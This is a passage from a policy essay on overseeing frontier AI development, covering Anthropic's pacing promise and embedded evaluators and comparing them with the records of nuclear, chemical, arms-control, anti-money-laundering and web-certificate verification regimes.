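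Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the promise to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days to that period. The criticism is fair if the wait stays at 14 days, though Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. For now, the promise is useful mainly because embedded evaluators could check whether it is kept.

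A company that slows down alone also gives its competitors a chance to catch up. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before he announced the delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Amodei also expects competition to push companies toward safer practices, in what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A company gains by looking safer, and no one has to accuse or catch a rival. This works only for practices that recruits can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a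 practice just because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks the standard at the "top" is still far too low.

In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-like access. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. He still welcomes them because the assessors are good and OpenAI accepted them voluntarily.

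If several companies do pace themselves, their evaluators will need comparable methods. A competitor will not be reassured that Anthropic has slowed down if the competitor's own evaluators measure speed differently. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that inconsistent tests make results hard to compare. She also warned that an evaluator who tests only a model may overlook the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

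### Who can refuse to be watched

An arrangement is adversarial only if one party can inspect the other without its permission. A prosecutor with a search warrant can do this. A restaurant critic who has to book under her own name may be just as eager to find fault, but the owner can turn her away.

| Arrangement | Can the watched party refuse? | Who gains from exposing misconduct? |
|---|---|---|
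| MAIM | It cannot refuse espionage, but it can refuse visits to its data centers | The rival state |
| Regime complex | Usually, by staying out or choosing a friendlier institution | Nobody in particular |
| Cross-testing by OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, by closing access | The competitor |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, unless a law requires access | The evaluator, whose reputation depends on finding problems |

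Only MAIM is fully adversarial, and even that proposal calls for cooperation on transparency and on where states build data centers. In the cross-tests, the companies had a competitor's motive to find faults in each other's models, but the tests depended on consent. Nearly every part of the regime complex also relies on consent.

Embedded evaluators are harder to classify. If Anthropic expelled METR, METR could say so publicly, and customers and recruits might take notice. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep giving METR access, but a company hiding something serious might still prefer bad publicity to being found out.

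Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can severely penalize a bank that ignores them, and METR has no such power. Amodei partly accepts the point, since he has asked governments from the start to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic. His November essay lists five principles for federal legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing.

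Under such a law, companies could no longer refuse. But someone in government would have to decide who qualifies as an evaluator, how much evaluators may see, and what happens to a company that obstructs them. That would in effect create a central regulator at the national level. Anthropic has given itself until December 15 to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

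## The record of international inspectorates

Outside evaluators have worked inside an AI company for only a few months, but international inspectors have visited nuclear plants for more than 60 years and chemical plants for almost 30. Their record is the best evidence on how a central agency for AI might perform. They have had successes, but in most serious cases of cheating, someone else noticed first.

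### From owning uranium to inspecting it

The American plan that Gromyko rejected in 1946 is named after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the UN. It grew out of a US government report that Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, helped write. Oppenheimer and his colleagues doubted that inspection alone could stop countries from secretly using their nuclear programs to build weapons. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, so that anyone else who mined uranium for any purpose would be breaking the rules.

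They also thought a pure police force would have trouble hiring. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) quotes their warning that such a job "does not appeal to the imagination". An AI agency would have the same problem, because the engineers it needed could be building models instead.

Baruch also proposed that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk, and the talks ended without an agreement.

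The IAEA was a much more modest body when it opened in 1957, and it owned no mines. It helped governments with nuclear power and medicine, and in exchange it checked that they did not use the material for military purposes. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear weapons specialist quoted in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, says most members still care more about the help.

### How safeguards work

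Safeguards are mainly a form of accounting. A government reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh it, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind so that they will know if anyone moves it before their next visit.

The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It decides how often to inspect by estimating how quickly a country with everything else ready could turn the material into bomb components.

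| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal, or metal made of highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of the same materials | The same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Before the 2025 war, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. About 265 kg of that was uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, which equals 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. This is the basis for the frequent statement that Iran had enough for ten bombs.

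In principle, inspectors should be able to detect a theft of nuclear material in about the time it takes to convert the material into bomb components (Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). In practice, the International Atomic Energy Agency's goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, according to a July 2025 letter to Tehran described in IAEA (2025). A country that was ready to build a bomb and took uranium metal the day after an inspection could finish the components almost three weeks before the next one.

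In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Scher and colleagues count more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that it has in place. The agency does this work with roughly 300 inspectors and around €150 million a year, and has complained that its funding lags behind demand. That sum is still more than 15 times the budget of the US government's AI testing center.

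The agency's glossary also lists ways a government can cheat, such as replacing real fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant during a visit. A data center operator could borrow chips in the same way, unless inspectors recorded serial numbers or visited both sites at once. But the biggest weakness of the original system was that it covered only what a government had declared.

### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

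Iraq exploited the limits on inspectors' access in the 1980s. Inspectors visited its declared reactors about twice a year while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at the same complex that the inspectors had no right to enter. Western intelligence agencies badly underestimated the program.

Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program was discovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. A defector described the enrichment equipment. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The IAEA mapped and dismantled the program, backed by sanctions and the threat of more war. Iraq later admitted that in 1990 it had also started a crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards.

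The IAEA's main reform was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997. A country that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops, and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary. By mid-2025, more than 140 of the 191 states with IAEA safeguards agreements also had the protocol.

North Korea is the best example of inspectors catching a cheat themselves. It told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, but the chemistry of the agency's samples showed that it had done so several times. When the agency demanded to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had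 caught the deception early enough for governments to act, but neither they nor anyone else had a lasting way to make North Korea stop.

Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and seven months later the United States told the IAEA that it had been a nuclear reactor. Inspectors arrived too late to examine the building because Syria had cleared the site, but they still found particles of man-made uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor and reported Syria to the Security Council, which did nothing. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in 2024, the new government was more cooperative, and UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) mentions renewed inspection efforts in Syria.

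### Iran since 2002

Exiled dissidents exposed Iran's secret nuclear program in 2002. The IAEA then inspected the sites and found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its program and much closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues note that IAEA reports still showed Iran keeping to the limits when the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began to exceed them as American sanctions took effect again. An inspectorate can verify a country's compliance with a deal but cannot make the other parties honor it.

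The Additional Protocol was useful in this period. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran of hiding nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. IAEA inspectors used their wider rights under the protocol to take samples there, and over 2019 and 2020 the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at that site and two others that Iran had not declared. The inspectors learned where to look from intelligence, and their samples were more convincing to other governments than Israel's word would have been.

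Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. It also stopped the required practice of telling the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one, and is the only country with a significant nuclear program and a full safeguards agreement that refuses to do so. On June 12, 2025, the agency's board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel attacked Iran that morning. The United States joined the attack on June 22, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. They have still not seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

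Inspectors returned for a few months. In November 2025, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that they had been to many of the sites that the bombing had not hit (IAEA (2025)). Iran canceled the agreement that allowed those visits on November 20, the day the board passed another resolution about its program. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. Since then, the agency has inspected only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, where the reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched far too little for a bomb. In June, Grossi said that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim US–Iranian deal, but Tehran said they would do so only after a final deal (Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026)).

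The IAEA now relies partly on commercial satellite images. According to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the images showed regular vehicle traffic in February at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored much of its enriched uranium. They could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and complained that the IAEA had been unable to track the country's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while President Trump threatens to bomb its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). In early December, its nuclear chief said that the agency had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's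 leader had not authorized talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

Iran has an interest in hiding what it still has. But its worry that information given to inspectors might help the next attack has some basis, and a government could worry about the same thing when showing inspectors its data centers. The bombing also left the outside world knowing much less. Before it, the IAEA could say to within a few kilograms how much uranium enriched to 60 percent Iran had, but afterwards nobody outside Iran could say publicly with any confidence where that uranium was.

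### The chemical weapons inspectorate

Unlike the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has overseen the disarmament of the great powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows no member to keep chemical weapons. The 193 members include the United States and Russia, which had declared by far the largest stockpiles. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

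The destruction of American and Russian chemical weapons under international inspection is the best precedent for a central agency that the most powerful countries would obey. But both countries had come to see those weapons as obsolete and expensive to guard, and both kept their nuclear weapons. Like Kissinger and Allison, Robert Trager doubts that great powers will give up a technology they need. He told CyberScoop that great powers had never agreed to limit a technology that was vital to their security and that no other weapon could replace. Advanced AI is such a technology for the United States and China.

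To inspect ordinary industry, the OPCW sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons, and monitors the most dangerous most closely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar system for AI chips, argues that the OPCW's methods make it hard to run a secret chemical weapons program. Syria nonetheless kept part of its program secret for years.

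Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters vote. Few inspectors have stronger formal powers, yet no member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal how its spies knew where to look, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The accused could also retaliate with a demand of its own. Even if an inspection went ahead, access might be slow, since the host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to negotiate it. Such a delay would be a greater problem for AI inspections, because a model can be deleted much faster than a chemical plant can be dismantled.

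Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Chemical attacks continued, and victims, doctors and people with cameras reported them first. Investigators from the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, then collected samples and interviewed witnesses. At first they could only say whether someone had used a chemical weapon. After Russia blocked the renewal of a separate UN team that could name the culprit, the members voted in 2018 to give the OPCW that power. In 2020 it blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. The members suspended Syria's voting rights a year later, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council.

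The OPCW could get around a Russian veto to find facts, because its members can decide by a two-thirds majority, but it could not get around one to impose punishment.

Russia has also had its own disputes with the OPCW. In March 2018, British scientists identified the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in Salisbury. Britain and its allies expelled Russian diplomats that month, before laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the British finding in April. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW said at the time that the evidence was "insufficiently substantiated" and opened no official investigation. Moscow makes similar accusations against Kyiv and expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to Fenin's *Следствие везли* (2026). Russia has meanwhile failed four times in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council,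 most recently in November, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Other members can penalize Russia diplomatically, but they are far from being able to stop it.

### Who noticed first

| Case | First to notice | What inspectors added | Who had to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear program | A defector and foreign intelligence, after a war | A full account, and its dismantling | The Security Council, with armies nearby |
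| North Korea's plutonium | IAEA inspectors | Proof that the declaration was false | The United States, through a deal that collapsed |
| Iran's nuclear program | Exiled dissidents | Proof of violations, then monitoring of the 2015 deal | The Security Council, and later American and Israeli bombers |
| Syria's reactor | Israeli and American intelligence | Uranium particles and an official finding | Israel, before the inspectors knew |
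| Syria's chemical attacks | Victims and doctors | Samples, and the name of the culprit | The United States in 2013, and Russia blocked most later efforts |
| The Salisbury attack | British investigators | Independent confirmation | Britain and its allies |

Inspectors were the first to detect the cheating in only one of the six cases. This count understates their value because it leaves out the cheating they deterred. As far as anyone knows, no country has built a bomb from material under IAEA safeguards without first expelling the inspectors, which is itself a clear warning. Countries that cheated have instead had to build secret plants, which is slow and expensive and gives spies and dissidents something to find.

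The table also suggests that central inspection depends on adversaries. Rivals and dissidents provided most of the tips, and the inspectors made them believable to countries that didn't trust the source. The role of rivals fits Brin's argument, but an accusation from Israel alone would have persuaded few countries friendly to Iran.

Wasil and colleagues go further and conclude that verification is essential. They compare the two inspectorates with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and only three full-time support staff. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a secret program with more than 50,000 people, which came to light only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. But Iraq deceived the IAEA, which did have inspectors, so inspectors might not have caught the Soviet program either. The treaties differed more clearly in how their members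 responded. The IAEA's members strengthened their system after Iraq, while members of the biological treaty spent years on a verification plan that the United States rejected in 2001. The United States said a cheat could still hide work in undeclared buildings, and it also worried about companies' secrets.

Wasil and colleagues also draw lessons about how to design an agency. International agencies usually reserve seats for countries with advanced technology, as the IAEA does with 13 of the 35 seats on its board, and the United States and China would probably insist on the same for AI. If an agency needs unanimity, one member can obstruct its decisions. Russia has obstructed updates to the list of controlled goods in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology. Wasil and colleagues recommend offering members a share of AI's benefits.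 Robichaud was less sure this would attract anyone, because poorer countries need help to build a reactor but may be able to get AI through the market.

Finally, an inspectorate may need to work only for a while. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, expects compliance to rise and fall with politics, and argues that the aim should be to gain time for safety research. By that standard, the 2015 Iran deal was a partial success, since it held Iran's program back for more than three years, which would be a long time in AI. But the deal came more than a decade after the first revelations about the program, and AI developers are unlikely to wait that long.

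### Uranium compared with chips

An AI inspectorate could track chips with many of the methods the IAEA uses to track uranium, but it would have much more trouble finding out what the chips were used for.

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 percent, a loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go undetected. Chips are separate objects, so inspectors can count them instead of estimating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting chips by unique identifiers as feasible in less than a year.

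A significant quantity can be calculated even for chips. About 8,000 chips as fast as those in the Northlight example would reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a year, so an inspectorate would have to notice if a few thousand went missing. But the 8 kg for plutonium reflects physics and has barely needed to change in decades, whereas the number for chips would keep falling as developers found more efficient methods. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, in four years 500 chips could do what takes 8,000 now. Faster chips would lower the number further. Developers may also be able to spread the work across chips in different places. CyberScoop cites an early example, GPT-JT, which the company Together trained in 2022 on a mix of chips joined by slow internet connections.

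Nuclear inspectors also benefit from the traces that uranium leaves. At Turquzabad, particles remained on a wall after the material itself was gone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that computing leaves nothing comparable. Inspectors at a data center could not tell from the hardware whether it had run a permitted or a forbidden calculation. During a training run, they can learn something from its power use, heat and network traffic, but afterwards they would depend on records that the operator might have altered.

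This would make a gap in access much more damaging to AI inspections than to nuclear ones. If inspectors return to Isfahan and can weigh all 440.9 kg of uranium, the missing year and a half will matter much less. Inspectors who returned to a data center after the same gap and found every chip in place would still not know what the chips had been used for. An AI inspectorate would therefore need nearly continuous monitoring, which visits alone cannot provide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges physical inspection of data centers possible today but too labor-intensive to be continuous. Cameras would help little, because a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is calculating.

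Nuclear inspectors can also use uranium's enrichment level to distinguish civilian from military uses. The fuel at Bushehr is 4.5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. There is no comparable measurement for an AI model, and the same model may help one user design a medicine and another a poison. Chemical inspectors have a similar difficulty with chlorine, which Syria dropped on its own towns. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon but does not list it on its schedules, because water companies and factories need it so widely. Most AI chips also do ordinary work, though they are less common than chlorine.

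Chips that run a chatbot today can start training a forbidden model as soon as someone loads different software, whereas converting uranium takes weeks or months. But the training itself is slow. Northlight's run took 87 days, so an inspectorate that visited every month would have had at least two chances to catch it.

Inspectors lose this advantage once training is over. The OPCW could watch Russia and the United States burn or neutralize their declared weapons and be sure those weapons no longer existed, but a company that deleted a dangerous model in front of inspectors could still have a copy in another country. "All it takes is one person to leak the model," the defense analyst Paul Scharre told CyberScoop. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to do most of its useful work before a model was finished, whereas the nuclear and chemical agencies often had years to correct a mistake.

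## The record of mutual monitoring

The IAEA never inspected the American or Russian arsenals, so the two countries inspected each other's from 1988 to 2020, with one gap of 16 months. Governments also grade one another's laws against money laundering, and browser makers stop trusting companies that carelessly certify websites. All three arrangements have exposed rule-breaking by powerful parties, but the consequences have differed.

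### Counting missiles

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), and more than two-thirds were Soviet.

Satellites could photograph missile bases but not the inside of a factory. According to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, this was a problem at Votkinsk, a Soviet plant in the Urals that used to make the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked very similar from outside. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived outside the gates and checked what came out, while a Soviet team did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

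Other inspectors visited at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. They also recorded what each side had at the start and watched the missiles being destroyed. Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to the State Department's International Information Programs office.

The inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a forbidden cruise missile. American intelligence later explained how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for other uses, such as launch from ships. It then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal, but together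 they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

Russia denied this and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometers. The two sides argued in the treaty's joint commission, where nobody could rule on who was right. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Resident inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have prevented the violation, because a different company made the missile. The United States detected the cheating and had years to respond, but it could not make Russia stop.

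### Counting warheads

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Satellites and other intelligence provided most of the evidence, and the treaty barred either side from interfering with them. Twice a year the two countries exchanged databases of their forces, and in between they notified each other when a missile moved or changed status. Each missile had its own identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left the factory at Votkinsk.

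Satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so the treaty also allowed 18 inspections a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes how the ten most important ones worked. When an American team arrived at a Russian missile base, the Russians told the team how many warheads were on each missile there, and the Americans then chose one missile to check. The Russians could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the Americans had to be able to count them. If the Americans counted five covered shapes on a missile declared to carry four, they would know the declaration was false.

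This was enough to make cheating risky. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, ten random checks would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With twenty checks over two years, the chance would rise to 88 percent.

Each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011. By February 2018, when the limits became binding, the two countries had carried out 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia declared 1,444 warheads and the United States 1,350. Inspections continued through Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, so the system could work without good relations between the two governments.

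New START inspections depended on both the United States and Russia wanting them. In March 2020 the two countries agreed to pause inspections because of Covid. They continued to send notifications, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but that August Russia refused to let inspectors back in. *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reports Russia's complaint that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. Washington replied that sanctions did not stop them. The treaty's joint commission could have discussed the dispute in Cairo in November, but Russia called off the meeting. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Inspectors could still have counted Russian warheads as well as they had in 2019, but Russia had decided that it had more to gain by keeping them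 out.

The United States could retaliate only weakly, by telling Russia less. It stopped sharing its own data in March 2023 and most notifications in June, and it canceled Russian inspectors' visas. The United States still warned Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

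After the visits stopped, the United States was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024. But it could not rule out that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). This uncertainty was tolerable because a few extra warheads would hardly change the nuclear balance. A small violation could matter more in AI if a single hidden project pulled far ahead.

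### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and said he wanted a better treaty. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). A US official, Christopher Yeaw, has since said Washington is "no longer bound" by them, according to RFE/RL. The mutual promise not to interfere with satellites lapsed with the treaty.

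Both countries have warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double, but calls this highly unlikely. The United States could arm its bombers within days or weeks, but arming its submarines would take many months because each has to return to port.

The United States wants the next treaty to include China, which had a little over 600 warheads at the start of 2026. China says the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In December the United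 States was still not negotiating limits with either Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

This record is discouraging for anyone who hopes that Washington and Beijing will inspect each other's data centers. Washington and Moscow had decades of practice, a clear definition of what to count, and weapons that both already understood. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that nuclear powers could verify a future deal with satellites alone, by making launchers and bombers easier to count from space. Satellites would be much less useful for verifying an AI deal because they cannot show what a data center's chips are calculating.

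### Grading other countries' laws

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, a small secretariat in Paris and no power to fine anyone. Even so, more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow its 40 recommendations and to let officials from other governments check whether they do.

In a mutual evaluation, a handful of experts from other countries' finance ministries, police forces and bank regulators read the laws of the country under review, then spend about two weeks there interviewing officials and bankers. They grade the laws against the 40 recommendations and also grade whether the system achieves 11 practical results, such as convicting launderers and confiscating their money. Representatives of the member governments debate the experts' report before adopting it.

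A country with poor grades usually has a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF can put it on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and give it a list of tasks. The FATF also has a much shorter blacklist, which has included Iran and North Korea, and asks other countries to take measures against those on it.

The process took six years in South Africa. Evaluators visited in late 2019, and their report, published in October 2021, found serious shortcomings on 20 of the 40 recommendations. In December 2022 South Africa passed two laws to avoid the grey list, one of which amended five older laws. The FATF listed it anyway in February 2023, largely because the country was not investigating and prosecuting enough serious cases. South Africa completed 22 tasks and got off the list in October 2025.

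There is good evidence that listing changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that it significantly increased the number of countries that made financing terrorism a crime. She argues that international banks treat a listed country as risky and move money elsewhere, even though the FATF does not tell them to leave grey-listed countries. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP after a grey-listing. The exact figure is doubtful, since listed countries often have other economic problems, but governments clearly want to avoid being listed. This is close to Brin's idea that outsiders should punish misconduct by refusing to do business.

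Rivals have used the FATF against each other too. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, and India's foreign minister reportedly boasted in 2021 that India had kept it there. Pakistan called this proof that the process was political. But during those years a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States blame him for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. India's hostility gave it a reason to keep pressing when a more neutral country might have lost interest.

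It is much less clear that better laws have reduced money laundering. In its own 2022 review, the FATF found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent a decade earlier. But 97 percent of those it had assessed scored only low or moderate at getting banks and other businesses to prevent laundering. Passing a law is quicker than training prosecutors, and an evaluator can check the law without a site visit.

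The researchers Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients find out who their customers are, as the FATF's standards require. Posing as customers, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the rules much more often than firms in the United States and other rich countries.

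That result supports another criticism, that the FATF is stricter with weak countries than with strong ones. Its first blacklist, in 2000, named 15 countries and territories, none of which was a member. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for preventing people from hiding who owns a company, but the United States never went on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, which removed nearly all of the law's effect. A poor country that did this while on the grey list would probably stay on it.

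The FATF has partly accepted the criticism. Under rules it announced in October 2024, it concentrates on its own members, high-income countries and places with large financial sectors, and usually leaves the poorest countries alone. It is less clear whether the members will list a powerful country. They suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but turned down Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist it.

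### Certificates for websites

When someone visits her bank's website, her browser checks that the computer it reaches belongs to the bank. The computer presents a certificate, a small file that links the web address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, usually a company, has signed the file after checking that the applicant controls the address. Every browser uses a list of authorities trusted by its maker or the maker of the operating system. If an authority on the list signed the certificate, the page opens. Otherwise the browser shows a warning, and most people don't continue to the site.

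This is the closest existing parallel to Brin's proposal that banks check an AI's identity and refuse to deal with it if the check fails. One difference is that bank customers do not have to decide whom to trust, because their browser does it for them.

This system is weak because almost any authority can sign a certificate for any address. A criminal who wants to impersonate Google can therefore break into the least careful authority. In the summer of 2011 someone did this to DigiNotar, a small Dutch company, and created at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19, canceled some of the certificates and told the public nothing. Meanwhile, someone used a false certificate for Google to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

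On August 28 an Iranian user posted on a Google forum that his Chrome browser had rejected Google's certificate. Chrome happened to contain a list of the authorities that Google really used. A day later Google, Mozilla and Microsoft announced that they would stop trusting DigiNotar, which was bankrupt within a month. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, at first exempted certificates used by the Dutch government, at that government's request, but dropped the exemption a few days later.

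### Logs that anyone can read

Google could protect its own address in Chrome, but a small bank could not, so Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates unless they come with signed receipts from at least two logs. A bank can search the logs, or pay someone to watch them, to find any certificate for its address that it did not order.

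To guard against a dishonest operator removing an embarrassing entry, the log combines all its entries into a single short code, a kind of fingerprint. It fingerprints each certificate, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one is left. If the operator alters an old entry, the final fingerprint changes, and anyone who saved the earlier one can prove that something is wrong. To show that one certificate is among a billion, the log needs to supply only about 30 fingerprints, one for each round of pairing it takes to reduce a billion to one.

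In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had not requested. Symantec, a much larger company than DigiNotar, had issued it. Symantec's authorities accounted for over 30 percent of valid certificates by Google's count. Symantec called the certificate a test and reported 23 such certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec eventually counted over 2,600.

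In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who ran a business that monitored the logs, found another batch of improper Symantec certificates. An investigation showed that Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates with little supervision. Google said this affected at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec admitted to 127 and called Google's claims exaggerated. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor later that year, and Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in stages.

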